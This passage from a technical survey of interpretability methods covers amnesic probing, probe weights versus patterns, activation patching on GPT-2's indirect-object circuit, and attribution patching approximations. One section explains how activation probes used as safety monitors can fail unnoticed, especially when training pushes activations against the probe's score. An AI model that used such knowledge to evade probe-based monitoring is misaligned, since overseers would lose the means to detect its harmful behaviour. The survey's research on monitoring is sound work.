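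*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the original procedure, found the same overall pattern, and proposed two more precise ways to remove a property. Mean projection deletes only the directions that separate the class averages. LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents linear classifiers from detecting the property.

Neither projection nor LEACE guarantees that the information is gone. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a quadratic classifier can still recover a concept after either one, from the way the activation's entries vary together. In the simplest case, two numbers are each 1 or −1 at random and the label is their product. No linear classifier beats chance on them, but a small MLP learns the label easily, and a transformer has an MLP in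 every layer. Elazar and colleagues wrote that a model cannot use information on which a probe scores at chance, but that holds only if the rest of the model is as limited as the probe.

### Why the weights can mislead

Researchers often mistakenly treat a probe's weight vector w as the direction in which the model represents the property. Neuroscientists had been tempted to interpret classifiers trained on brain recordings in the same way, and *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed why this is a mistake.

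In their simplest example, adapted here to the landmarks, an activation has two numbers. The first is c + d, where c is a signal for the city and d is something unrelated, such as the length of the prompt. The second is d alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are w = (1, −1). The second number gets as large a weight as the first because it cancels d, although it contains nothing about the city.

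Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, since it extracts the signal, and distinguish it from the pattern a, which describes how the signal appears in the data. For a single property,

a ∝ Σw,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If c and d are independent with variances 1 and 4, the rows of Σ are (5, 4) and (4, 4), and Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The pattern correctly places the city in the first number only. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a number almost uncorrelated with the label (0.04) as to one with a correlation of 0.83.

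The difference matters when steering with a probe. Adding w to the activation would raise the first number but also lower the second, which would change d, whereas a change of city leaves d unchanged. For a property with two values, a simple alternative is the difference between the two class averages, which gives the same direction as the pattern of a least-squares probe. But a pattern is no better than a filter as evidence that the model uses the property. In the example with s and t, the pattern is (1, 1), although later layers use only t.

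In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual procedure with an encoding probe, which uses linear regression to predict the activations from a set of known properties. They then leave out one property at a time and measure how much more of the activations' variance goes unexplained. This puts properties on a common scale, which ordinary probes cannot do. In a speech model, leaving out the speech sounds increased the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker did, even though ordinary probes identified the speaker more accurately (94.5%, compared with 70.3% for the speech sound, each at its best layer).

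The method also helps when properties are correlated. An ordinary probe for grammar may succeed by recognising words, because many words nearly always play the same grammatical role. Shen and colleagues found that leaving out grammatical features made reconstruction worse even when the regression still had a vector for each word. That is better evidence that the models represent grammar than an accurate grammar probe would be.

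Shen and colleagues' rankings of different properties are less reliable than comparisons of the same property across models, because a property described by more numbers can explain more variance. When they compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the words' measured contribution fell to about 57% of its original size, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29%. As they acknowledge, the method is also observational, and a property can account for much of the variance without affecting the output.

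### New combinations and new data

A probe can also fail on inputs unlike its training examples, and superposition is one reason to expect this. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can represent concepts linearly, as a sum of directions, without a linear probe being able to read them. If 100 of a million concepts are active at a time, the paper estimates that about 920 dimensions are enough for a nonlinear method to recover the active ones, but that a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical residual stream has 4,096. The two estimates leave out constant factors, so they are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

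To see how such a probe goes wrong, suppose a model with two dimensions represents "Paris" as (1, 0), "building" as (0, 1) and "sport" as (−0.6, −0.8), and adds the vectors for whichever concepts apply.

1. The Eiffel Tower, a building in Paris, is (1, 1).
2. Wembley Stadium, a building for sport elsewhere, is (−0.6, 0.2).
3. The football club Paris Saint-Germain, which is Paris and sport, is (0.4, −0.8).

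Suppose a researcher trains a linear "Paris" probe on the Eiffel Tower and Wembley. The probe with the widest margin has weights proportional to (2, 1). It scores the Eiffel Tower 3 and Wembley −1, with the threshold halfway between them at 1. Paris Saint-Germain scores 0, below the threshold, so the probe wrongly classifies it as outside Paris. More varied training data would help, because a probe that used only the first of the two numbers representing each example would classify all three correctly. When many more concepts overlap, there may be no linear probe that works for every combination.

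Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran this kind of test on artificial activations, training on some combinations of concepts and testing on others. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes were about 83% accurate on new combinations. A classifier was 92% accurate when it used sparse codes from a learned dictionary, computed by a separate optimisation for every input. With more concepts, this method learned poor dictionaries and became less accurate than the probes. With the true dictionary, it stayed about 97% accurate even at 10,000 concepts, but nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model.

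SAEs gave no consistent advantage over probes in these tests. In the published abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which computes all the latents in a single pass. A later version of the paper attributes it to the dictionary instead, because replacing the encoder with a separate optimisation for every input did not help. Their tests on real language models involve only familiar combinations, where the probe and the sparse codes differed by about 0.2 points. It is therefore unknown how badly probes on real models fail on unfamiliar combinations.

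There is more direct evidence that probes on real models perform worse when the data change. Probes for whether a statement is true have failed on changes as simple as negation, so *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) judges probes mainly by how well they transfer to new data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes could partly separate right from wrong answers on data like the training set, but they largely lost this ability when the training data came from a different kind of task. New probes trained on each dataset still worked well, so the activations still contained the information, but their relation to correctness had changed, most of all for long answers.

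Some of this loss is avoidable. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, had an AUROC of 0.630 on the school-level problems of GSM8K. Describing each activation by its relation to a fixed set of anchor examples raised this to 0.753. On another of the paper's tasks, the same change made almost no difference on average (0.779 with anchors and 0.783 without).

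### When prediction is enough

Someone who wants to know when a model has received a harmful request or is about to give a wrong answer may not care whether the model uses the information that the probe detects. Haufe and colleagues make the same distinction for brain recordings: a surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which tissue supports a function, while a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate only has to decode the patient's intention accurately. If only accuracy matters, the probe on s in the two-number example is a perfect monitor.

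The evidence partly supports this defence. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model had mixed up which facts in its prompt belonged to which entity, then froze them and changed the vocabulary, the irrelevant text or the amount of interfering material. On all six models and under each of the three changes, the probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did, with an average advantage of 0.100. Probes can sometimes be reused on a different model too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests, trained on a base model, work on a distilled successor without retraining. It also sets a sensible minimum standard, which is to check that access to activations helps by comparing any such probe with a classifier that sees only the text, on prompts whose wording does not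 give the answer away.

Even for monitoring, it helps to know what the model uses. A monitor on s works only while s and t agree. New data or further training could end that agreement without making the model worse at its task, so nobody could tell from its answers that the monitor had failed. The risk is greatest when developers use the probe's score as a training signal. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe stayed largely reliable if training could not adjust the activations directly to change the score. When training could do so, the original probe became much less reliable, although in most settings a new linear probe could still find the concept.

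## What can activation patching show about a model?

In the earlier two-number example, patching could show that the output depends on t and not on s. The researcher runs the same model twice on the same prompt, changing only one activation between runs. Because the model's computation is repeatable, any difference between the two outputs must come from that change. A doctor, by contrast, never sees how the same patient would have fared without the drug and has to estimate it from other patients.

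Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the result in the notation of causal mediation analysis, which studies how causes act through intermediate steps:

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x)).

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is the counterfactual prompt, M_e is the activation of component e, and Y is the measured output, such as the logit difference. S is the part of the prompt change's effect on Y that passes through e. Because S depends on x and x′ as well as e, a single patching result covers one component on one pair of prompts. Saying that a head matters for a task means generalising from many such results, and most disputes about patching are about this generalisation.

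### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they call indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases.

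In their account, three main groups of heads do the work.

1. Duplicate-token heads, at the second "John", detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject), at the last word, pick up this record and steer the next group away from "John".
3. Name movers, also at the last word, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including two "negative name movers" that lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen connections, such as its direct route to the logits. Ordinary patching cannot show whether a head acts on the logits directly or through a later head.

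Path patching identified three heads with large positive direct effects, but it did not show that they copy names. Wang and colleagues tested for copying separately. On average, the three heads put 59% of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers simulated a head attending entirely to one name, that name was among the head's five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

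### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Restoring an original activation in the counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and corrupting it in the original run tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two tests can disagree. Suppose components A and B feed into C, and all three are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual.

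| | Restore A alone in the counterfactual run | Corrupt A alone in the original run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0: no effect | 0 AND 1 = 0: the behaviour breaks |
| C = A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1: the behaviour returns | 0 OR 1 = 1: no effect |

Transformers can contain heads that act together like an AND gate, where a later head depends on an earlier one, or like an OR gate, where two heads do the same job. Restoring the activation of one head at a time can miss a head in the AND case, because the output needs both. Corrupting one at a time can miss a head in the OR case, because the other head still produces the output.

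Restoring activations finds a cross-section of a circuit, and the activations it identifies are sufficient only with the rest of the model in place. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and then restored only the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads. This recovered the whole logit difference (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery), although the duplicate-token heads were still corrupted. The restored activations already contained the information that those heads compute, and the name movers downstream responded to them as usual.

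### What the counterfactual prompt determines

A researcher can choose what to trace in the IOI sentence by choosing which names to change. The options below adapt Heimersheim and Nanda's list to this sentence, where the names appear in the order Mary, John, John.

| Names in the counterfactual prompt | What changes | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | The answer becomes John, in the other position | The answer's identity and position |
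| John, Mary, Mary | The answer becomes John, in the same position | The answer's identity only |
| Mary, John, Alice | No name repeats | Detection of the repeated name |
| Alice, Bob, Carol | Every name, and no name repeats | Nearly everything involved in the task |

The choice of which names to change affects which heads a researcher finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the last name, as in the first row, they found one of the three name mover heads by patching one head at a time and measuring the logit difference. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every version of the method.

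Well-chosen counterfactuals can also show what an activation contains, which a single swap of the whole vector cannot. Wang and colleagues tested whether duplicate-token heads and induction heads, which detect a repeated name in different ways, pass on the name itself or its position. Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with altered position information caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads caused. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop, so these heads mainly pass on the position. Patching a learned subspace instead of the whole vector is a more direct way to find out what an activation contains.

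Mueller and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual prompt replaces one name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which is different from producing the indirect object. MIB therefore fixes the counterfactuals for every prompt, which makes scores comparable, though they still depend on which counterfactuals were chosen.

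### Zero, average, noise or another prompt

Wang and colleagues first set activations to zero, but the results were noisy, perhaps because later components rely on an activation's average value as a fixed offset. They then replaced activations with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would still have contained that information. They averaged separately within each of their 15 sentence templates to preserve grammatical information.

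The circuit that researchers find can depend on what they replace an activation with, even when they know exactly what program the model runs. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". The model uses one of its connections only for token positions, which are the same for every input. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit if researchers set its activation to zero, which destroys the position information, but not if they replace the activation with its value on another input, which changes nothing.

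Earlier researchers had defined the true circuit by zero ablation but tested three automatic methods that replace activations with those from other inputs, or approximate doing so. The methods seemed to miss part of the circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues made the definitions match. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the explanation should include how the model decides that a name comes next, and mean ablation if that decision should be treated as given.

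Some influential work on factual recall created the corrupted run by adding random noise to the landmark's embedding. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in another landmark in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from the swap in their tests. But for some arithmetic tasks in another model, the swap gave the more concentrated result.

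Noise may mislead by putting the model into states it never normally enters. On ordinary IOI sentences, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise on the second "John", they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 after a swap of names. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swaps where possible. Mueller and colleagues likewise prefer values that the model produces on some input.

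That advice is good but only partly solves the problem. The combination of activations can still be unnatural even when each one is natural, since no real prompt would produce the Colosseum's vector alongside the Eiffel Tower's activations everywhere else. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that replacing only the connections in the IOI circuit with counterfactual values did more damage than replacing every connection in the model. This may be because replacing them all amounts to an ordinary run on the counterfactual prompt, while replacing only some creates a mixture. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation.

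### How much the measurement details matter

Activation patching can miss components because of how the output is measured. One negative name mover, head 10 of layer 11, lowers the right name's logit, so restoring its clean activation in a corrupted run should make the right name less likely. But the right name's probability in Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs was already only 0.03, so it could fall by at most 0.03. Their detection threshold was a fall of 0.027, and restoring the head lowered the probability by only 0.022, so the head was missed. They did detect it when they measured the logit difference instead.

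Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can also mislead. The model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability in the corrupted run, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. They suggest checking each answer's logit separately and computing several measures, which takes little extra compute once the model has run.

Miller and colleagues tested how the details of ablation affect a finished circuit's score. They surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They had ablated whole heads, replaced the heads' outputs with averages, and kept each head only at the token positions where the circuit needs it. Scores were much higher when Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections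 instead, and lower when they took replacement values from another prompt or ignored token positions. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25/2.25, or 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed the percentages first. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few reaching tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore come from errors on individual prompts that cancel out.

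Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit as its discoverers describe it. For a circuit defined by connections and positions, that means ablating connections at those positions. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't support the 87% figure. The IOI circuit is defined by connections and positions, and its median score under the matching test was well over 100%.

### Effects that do not add up

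Researchers usually patch components one at a time, but the separate effects need not sum to the joint effect. In the AND circuit, restoring A or B alone has no effect, while restoring both has an effect of 1. In a chain where A affects the output only through B, restoring A, B or both has an effect of 1, so the separate effects sum to twice the joint effect. Zhang and Nanda compared joint and summed effects for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using noise and probabilities as in the original work. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend starting with single layers and interpreting a group's result as applying to the group as a whole.

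Other components can also compensate for an ablated one. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they call backup name movers, had taken over the copying, and the researchers added eight of them to the circuit. They suspect the cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a theoretical result that ordinary training on data with a hierarchical structure can itself spread predictive power over several components, so that the others make up for the loss of one. That would be a more general cause than dropout.

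Heimersheim and Nanda argue that when a component is ablated, other components usually compensate for only part of the loss. In a study they cite, backups made up about 70% of the ablated component's contribution, and the remaining 30% was still easy to see. The effect is harder to see when compensation is more complete, as when the loss of three central heads caused only a 5% drop. Path patching handles this problem better because it can replace only a head's direct contribution to the logits. Later heads then never receive the change and cannot compensate for it, which allowed Wang and colleagues to find the name movers.

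Compensation makes it hard to know when a circuit is complete. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and either is enough, a circuit containing one copy reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compared the average logit differences F that remained:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

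If C contains only one copy and K is that copy, the circuit fails while the model still works, so the score is large. The 26-head circuit had low scores when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and a search for high-scoring ones found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore missing something. The high-scoring sets mixed heads from several groups in ways the researchers could not interpret.

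### Formal tests of circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests.

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to the original model's.
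- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that was added at random.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. A circuit for induction in a small transformer passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and another GPT-2 small circuit, which chooses a year later than a given one, failed all three. About 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the year circuit's, could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

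A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still closely match the model, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that always scored 1% below the model would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that no difference was detected, and the researchers did not measure how often each test would miss a real one.

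The minimality result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in their circuit contributes at least 1% of the logit difference. They measured each head's contribution after removing others that might do the same job. When those others are present, a redundant connection looks unnecessary. Which test is better depends on whether the explanation should include backups.

The same study also found that the IOI circuit, though an imperfect description of the mechanism, was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

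### Many circuits can pass the same test

A more basic objection is that even a perfect score may not identify a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, there were on average 536 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 places altogether.

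As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Some of the circuits may be smaller ones with idle parts added, but choosing the smallest circuits still did not single out one explanation.

Results from a six-neuron network may not carry over to language models. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, while making the network larger increased it. Language models learn far more tasks and are far larger, so the toy results don't show which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear at scale should show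 why.

Others would accept several explanations as long as each one makes correct predictions. Wang and colleagues tested a prediction on the IOI task. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" so that both names were repeated, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. But the prediction could have failed, and it tested the explanation on new inputs, which a high faithfulness score on the original prompts does not do.

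Stricter criteria can also rule out some competing circuits. A circuit fails Wang and colleagues' completeness test if it leaves out a working duplicate component, even if it gets every answer right. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also notes growing evidence that models reuse components across tasks, which would be surprising if circuits were arbitrary selections.

### Do circuits survive new samples and new choices?

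If many circuits fit the evidence, small changes in the data could change which one a researcher finds. Studies of this effect usually compare circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 70 have an index of 70/130, or about 0.54.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every connection on every prompt in their sample. The effects varied greatly between prompts, so the instability does not come only from the gradient approximations that most automatic methods use. Averaging over enough prompts gives stable estimates, but when a method keeps only connections above a cutoff, small errors in the averages can change which ones it keeps. Suppose two connections have average effects of 0.010 and 0.012, and each varies across prompts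 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of each average is about 0.006, so a new sample could easily reverse their order and replace one with the other in the circuit.

Some of the variation between circuits may reflect real differences in how the model does the task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that differently worded templates for the same task activate different circuits, and recommends searching for a separate circuit for each template. It also introduces a method whose circuits vary less between samples of 1,000 prompts, with similar faithfulness. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the examples.

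Unstable connections do not always matter in practice. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds circuits among SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and combines their directions to steer the model. The overlap between circuits found from two samples of examples, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The steering directions were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and so were their effects on behaviour. This similarity is reassuring for steering, but it is weak evidence for any particular connection, because averaging many directions hides which ones entered the circuit.

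*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the prompts and the analyst's choices, including the kind of ablation, the output measure and the cutoff for circuit size. The resulting circuits were more alike than random circuits of the same size, with an instability score of 0.27 against 0.42. But their agreement in function was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study covers one model and one task, so the size of the problem elsewhere is unknown. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely repeating the search on resampled prompts and reporting how much the circuit changes.

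## How close do fast approximations come to exact patching?

Exact patching already takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate run of the model for every component on every pair of prompts, and repeating a circuit search on resampled prompts multiplies that computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neurons to patch on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron separately at each position. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effects of all components with a fast approximation, then patch only the ones with the largest estimates.

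### Attribution patching

The standard estimate is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed. Let a be a component's activation on the Eiffel Tower prompt, a′ its activation on the Colosseum prompt, and m the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". Exact patching measures m(a′) − m(a). A Taylor expansion writes this change as

m(a′) − m(a) = (a′ − a)·∇m(a) + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀH(a′ − a) + …

The gradient ∇m(a) gives the slope of m with respect to each entry of a. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes themselves change. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

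estimate = (a′ − a)·∇m(a).

Suppose one neuron's activation is 2 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and 0.5 on the Colosseum prompt, and the slope of m with respect to it is 0.4. The estimated effect of patching it is (0.5 − 2) × 0.4 = −0.6.

The method is fast because one backward pass computes the gradient for every activation in the model, and one forward pass on each prompt gives all the values of a and a′. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore give estimates for every component on that pair of prompts, however many components there are.

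### Saturation and cancellation

The estimate is exact if m changes linearly as the activation moves from a to a′, but it can be far off otherwise. For example, if m = tanh(a), which levels off near 1 when a is large, moving a from 3 to 0 changes m by −0.995. But the slope at 3 is only 0.0099, so attribution patching predicts −3 × 0.0099, or about −0.03, which makes a component that accounts for nearly all of m look irrelevant. From 0 to 3, the starting slope is 1, so the prediction is 3, about three times the true change.

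Integrated gradients solves this problem by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. Five evenly spaced midpoints between 3 and 0 are 2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3. The average slope there is 0.332, which gives −3 × 0.332 ≈ −0.995, correct to three decimal places. The method needs a backward pass for each point.

Attention heads often saturate in this way. The softmax that produces a head's attention weights is nearly flat when almost all the weight is on one token, so the gradient-based estimate of the effect of changing the head's query or key (the two vectors whose match determines an attention weight) is close to zero. Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after that. Doing this for all the queries and keys together takes less compute than two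 extra forward passes.

AtP\* also addresses cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true effect. AtP\* recalculates the estimate once per layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the absolute values. Blocking the layer that carries the −4.5 leaves an estimate near 5, so the neuron no longer looks negligible. This needs an extra backward pass for every layer, and Kramár and colleagues found that it helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt pair.

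Both corrections target components that the estimate wrongly ranks low. These errors matter most to anyone who plans to check only the top of the list, because exact patching will expose overestimated components there but never reach underestimated ones far down the list. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the unchecked components and use the results to calculate an upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed. In tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than every alternative they tried, except their own improved versions of it.

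### How large the errors are

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared attribution patching estimates with exact patching on models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, they reported the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that adds the second term of the Taylor expansion, either once or in five smaller steps along the path from a to a′.

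| Model and task | Attribution patching | With second-order term | In five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Errors of this size can change which heads enter a circuit. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 belongs to Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect-object task. It ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4.

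The factual-recall figures may exaggerate the problem. On Gemma 2 2B, the error was 40.7% with the five-step correction and 40.6% with ten-step integrated gradients. The two methods also differed by only about half a percentage point on two other small models. Both should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Since they agree with each other but not with exact patching, the remaining error may come from a mismatch between what the estimates and the exact runs measure rather than from the curvature of m.

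Zhang and Wang's explanation of the approximation error is more useful than their correction for it. They found that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature at the patched component had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network (r = 0.04), so a correction based on the component alone made the estimates worse. But by their count, the second-order correction needs two backward passes for each head on each prompt, while exact patching needs only one forward pass for each head, so exact patching seems to take less computation. Their score for flagging unreliable estimates also requires the correction, because it is the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate.

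A later method from the same researchers uses the extra compute for exact patching instead. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch 256 neurons in a layer. Some are sampled from across the whole range of estimates, and the rest are the neurons with the largest estimates. The researchers then correct the estimate for every unpatched neuron using the median error in the sample. Compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% on Gemma 2 9B and by 14% to 18% on Qwen3 32B.

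The correction has to be calculated from a representative sample. When the researchers calculated it from the neurons with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings. A version that learns each head's typical error from earlier prompts had mixed results. It cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5 7B, probably because the earlier measurements had favoured heads with large estimates. On Gemma, the approach found nearly all of the ten most important neurons with or without the correction, so the correction matters mostly for measuring the sizes of many small effects.

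### Relevance patching

*RelP*, short for relevance patching (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a substitute from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older method for explaining neural networks passes the output back through the layers, using a different rule for each kind of layer. The rule for activation functions treats the function as multiplication by a fixed number, which avoids the worst effects of saturation but can overshoot. For tanh at a = 3, that number is 0.995/3 = 0.332. If a moves to 0, the predicted change is −0.995, which is correct. If a moves only to 1, the rule predicts −0.66, while the true change is −0.23 and the ordinary gradient predicts −0.02.

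Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how strongly each method's estimates correlated with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. Each cell in the table lists attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
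| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons across the eight models tested. The weakest results are for the largest model, Qwen2 7B. Results were good for a much smaller model from the same family, so the architecture alone is unlikely to be the cause, but one large model is too few to establish a trend with model size. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the estimates are the right size, since doubling all of them would leave the correlation unchanged.

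A fast approximation that closely matches exact patching in one model may not do so in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in one model and only 0.089 in the other, where it was not distinguishable from zero. Before relying on the estimates for a new model, researchers should compare them with exact patching on a sample of components.

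### From components to connections

A model has many more edges, or connections, than heads and MLPs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) adapts the estimate to edges. A later component's input is a sum that includes each earlier component's output, so the estimated effect of patching the edge from u to v is

(change in u's output) · (slope of m with respect to v's input).

EAP uses the same few passes to compute both factors for every edge. In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, exact patching takes O(n) forward passes for a model with n edges, so the number grows in proportion to n, while EAP takes O(1), a fixed number.

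EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slopes over Z points, and Mueller and colleagues use Z = 5. One version moves the input embeddings in steps from one prompt's values to the other's and recomputes the rest of the network at each step, which takes O(Z) passes. The other version moves the activations themselves, one layer at a time, which takes O(Z·L) passes in a model with L layers.

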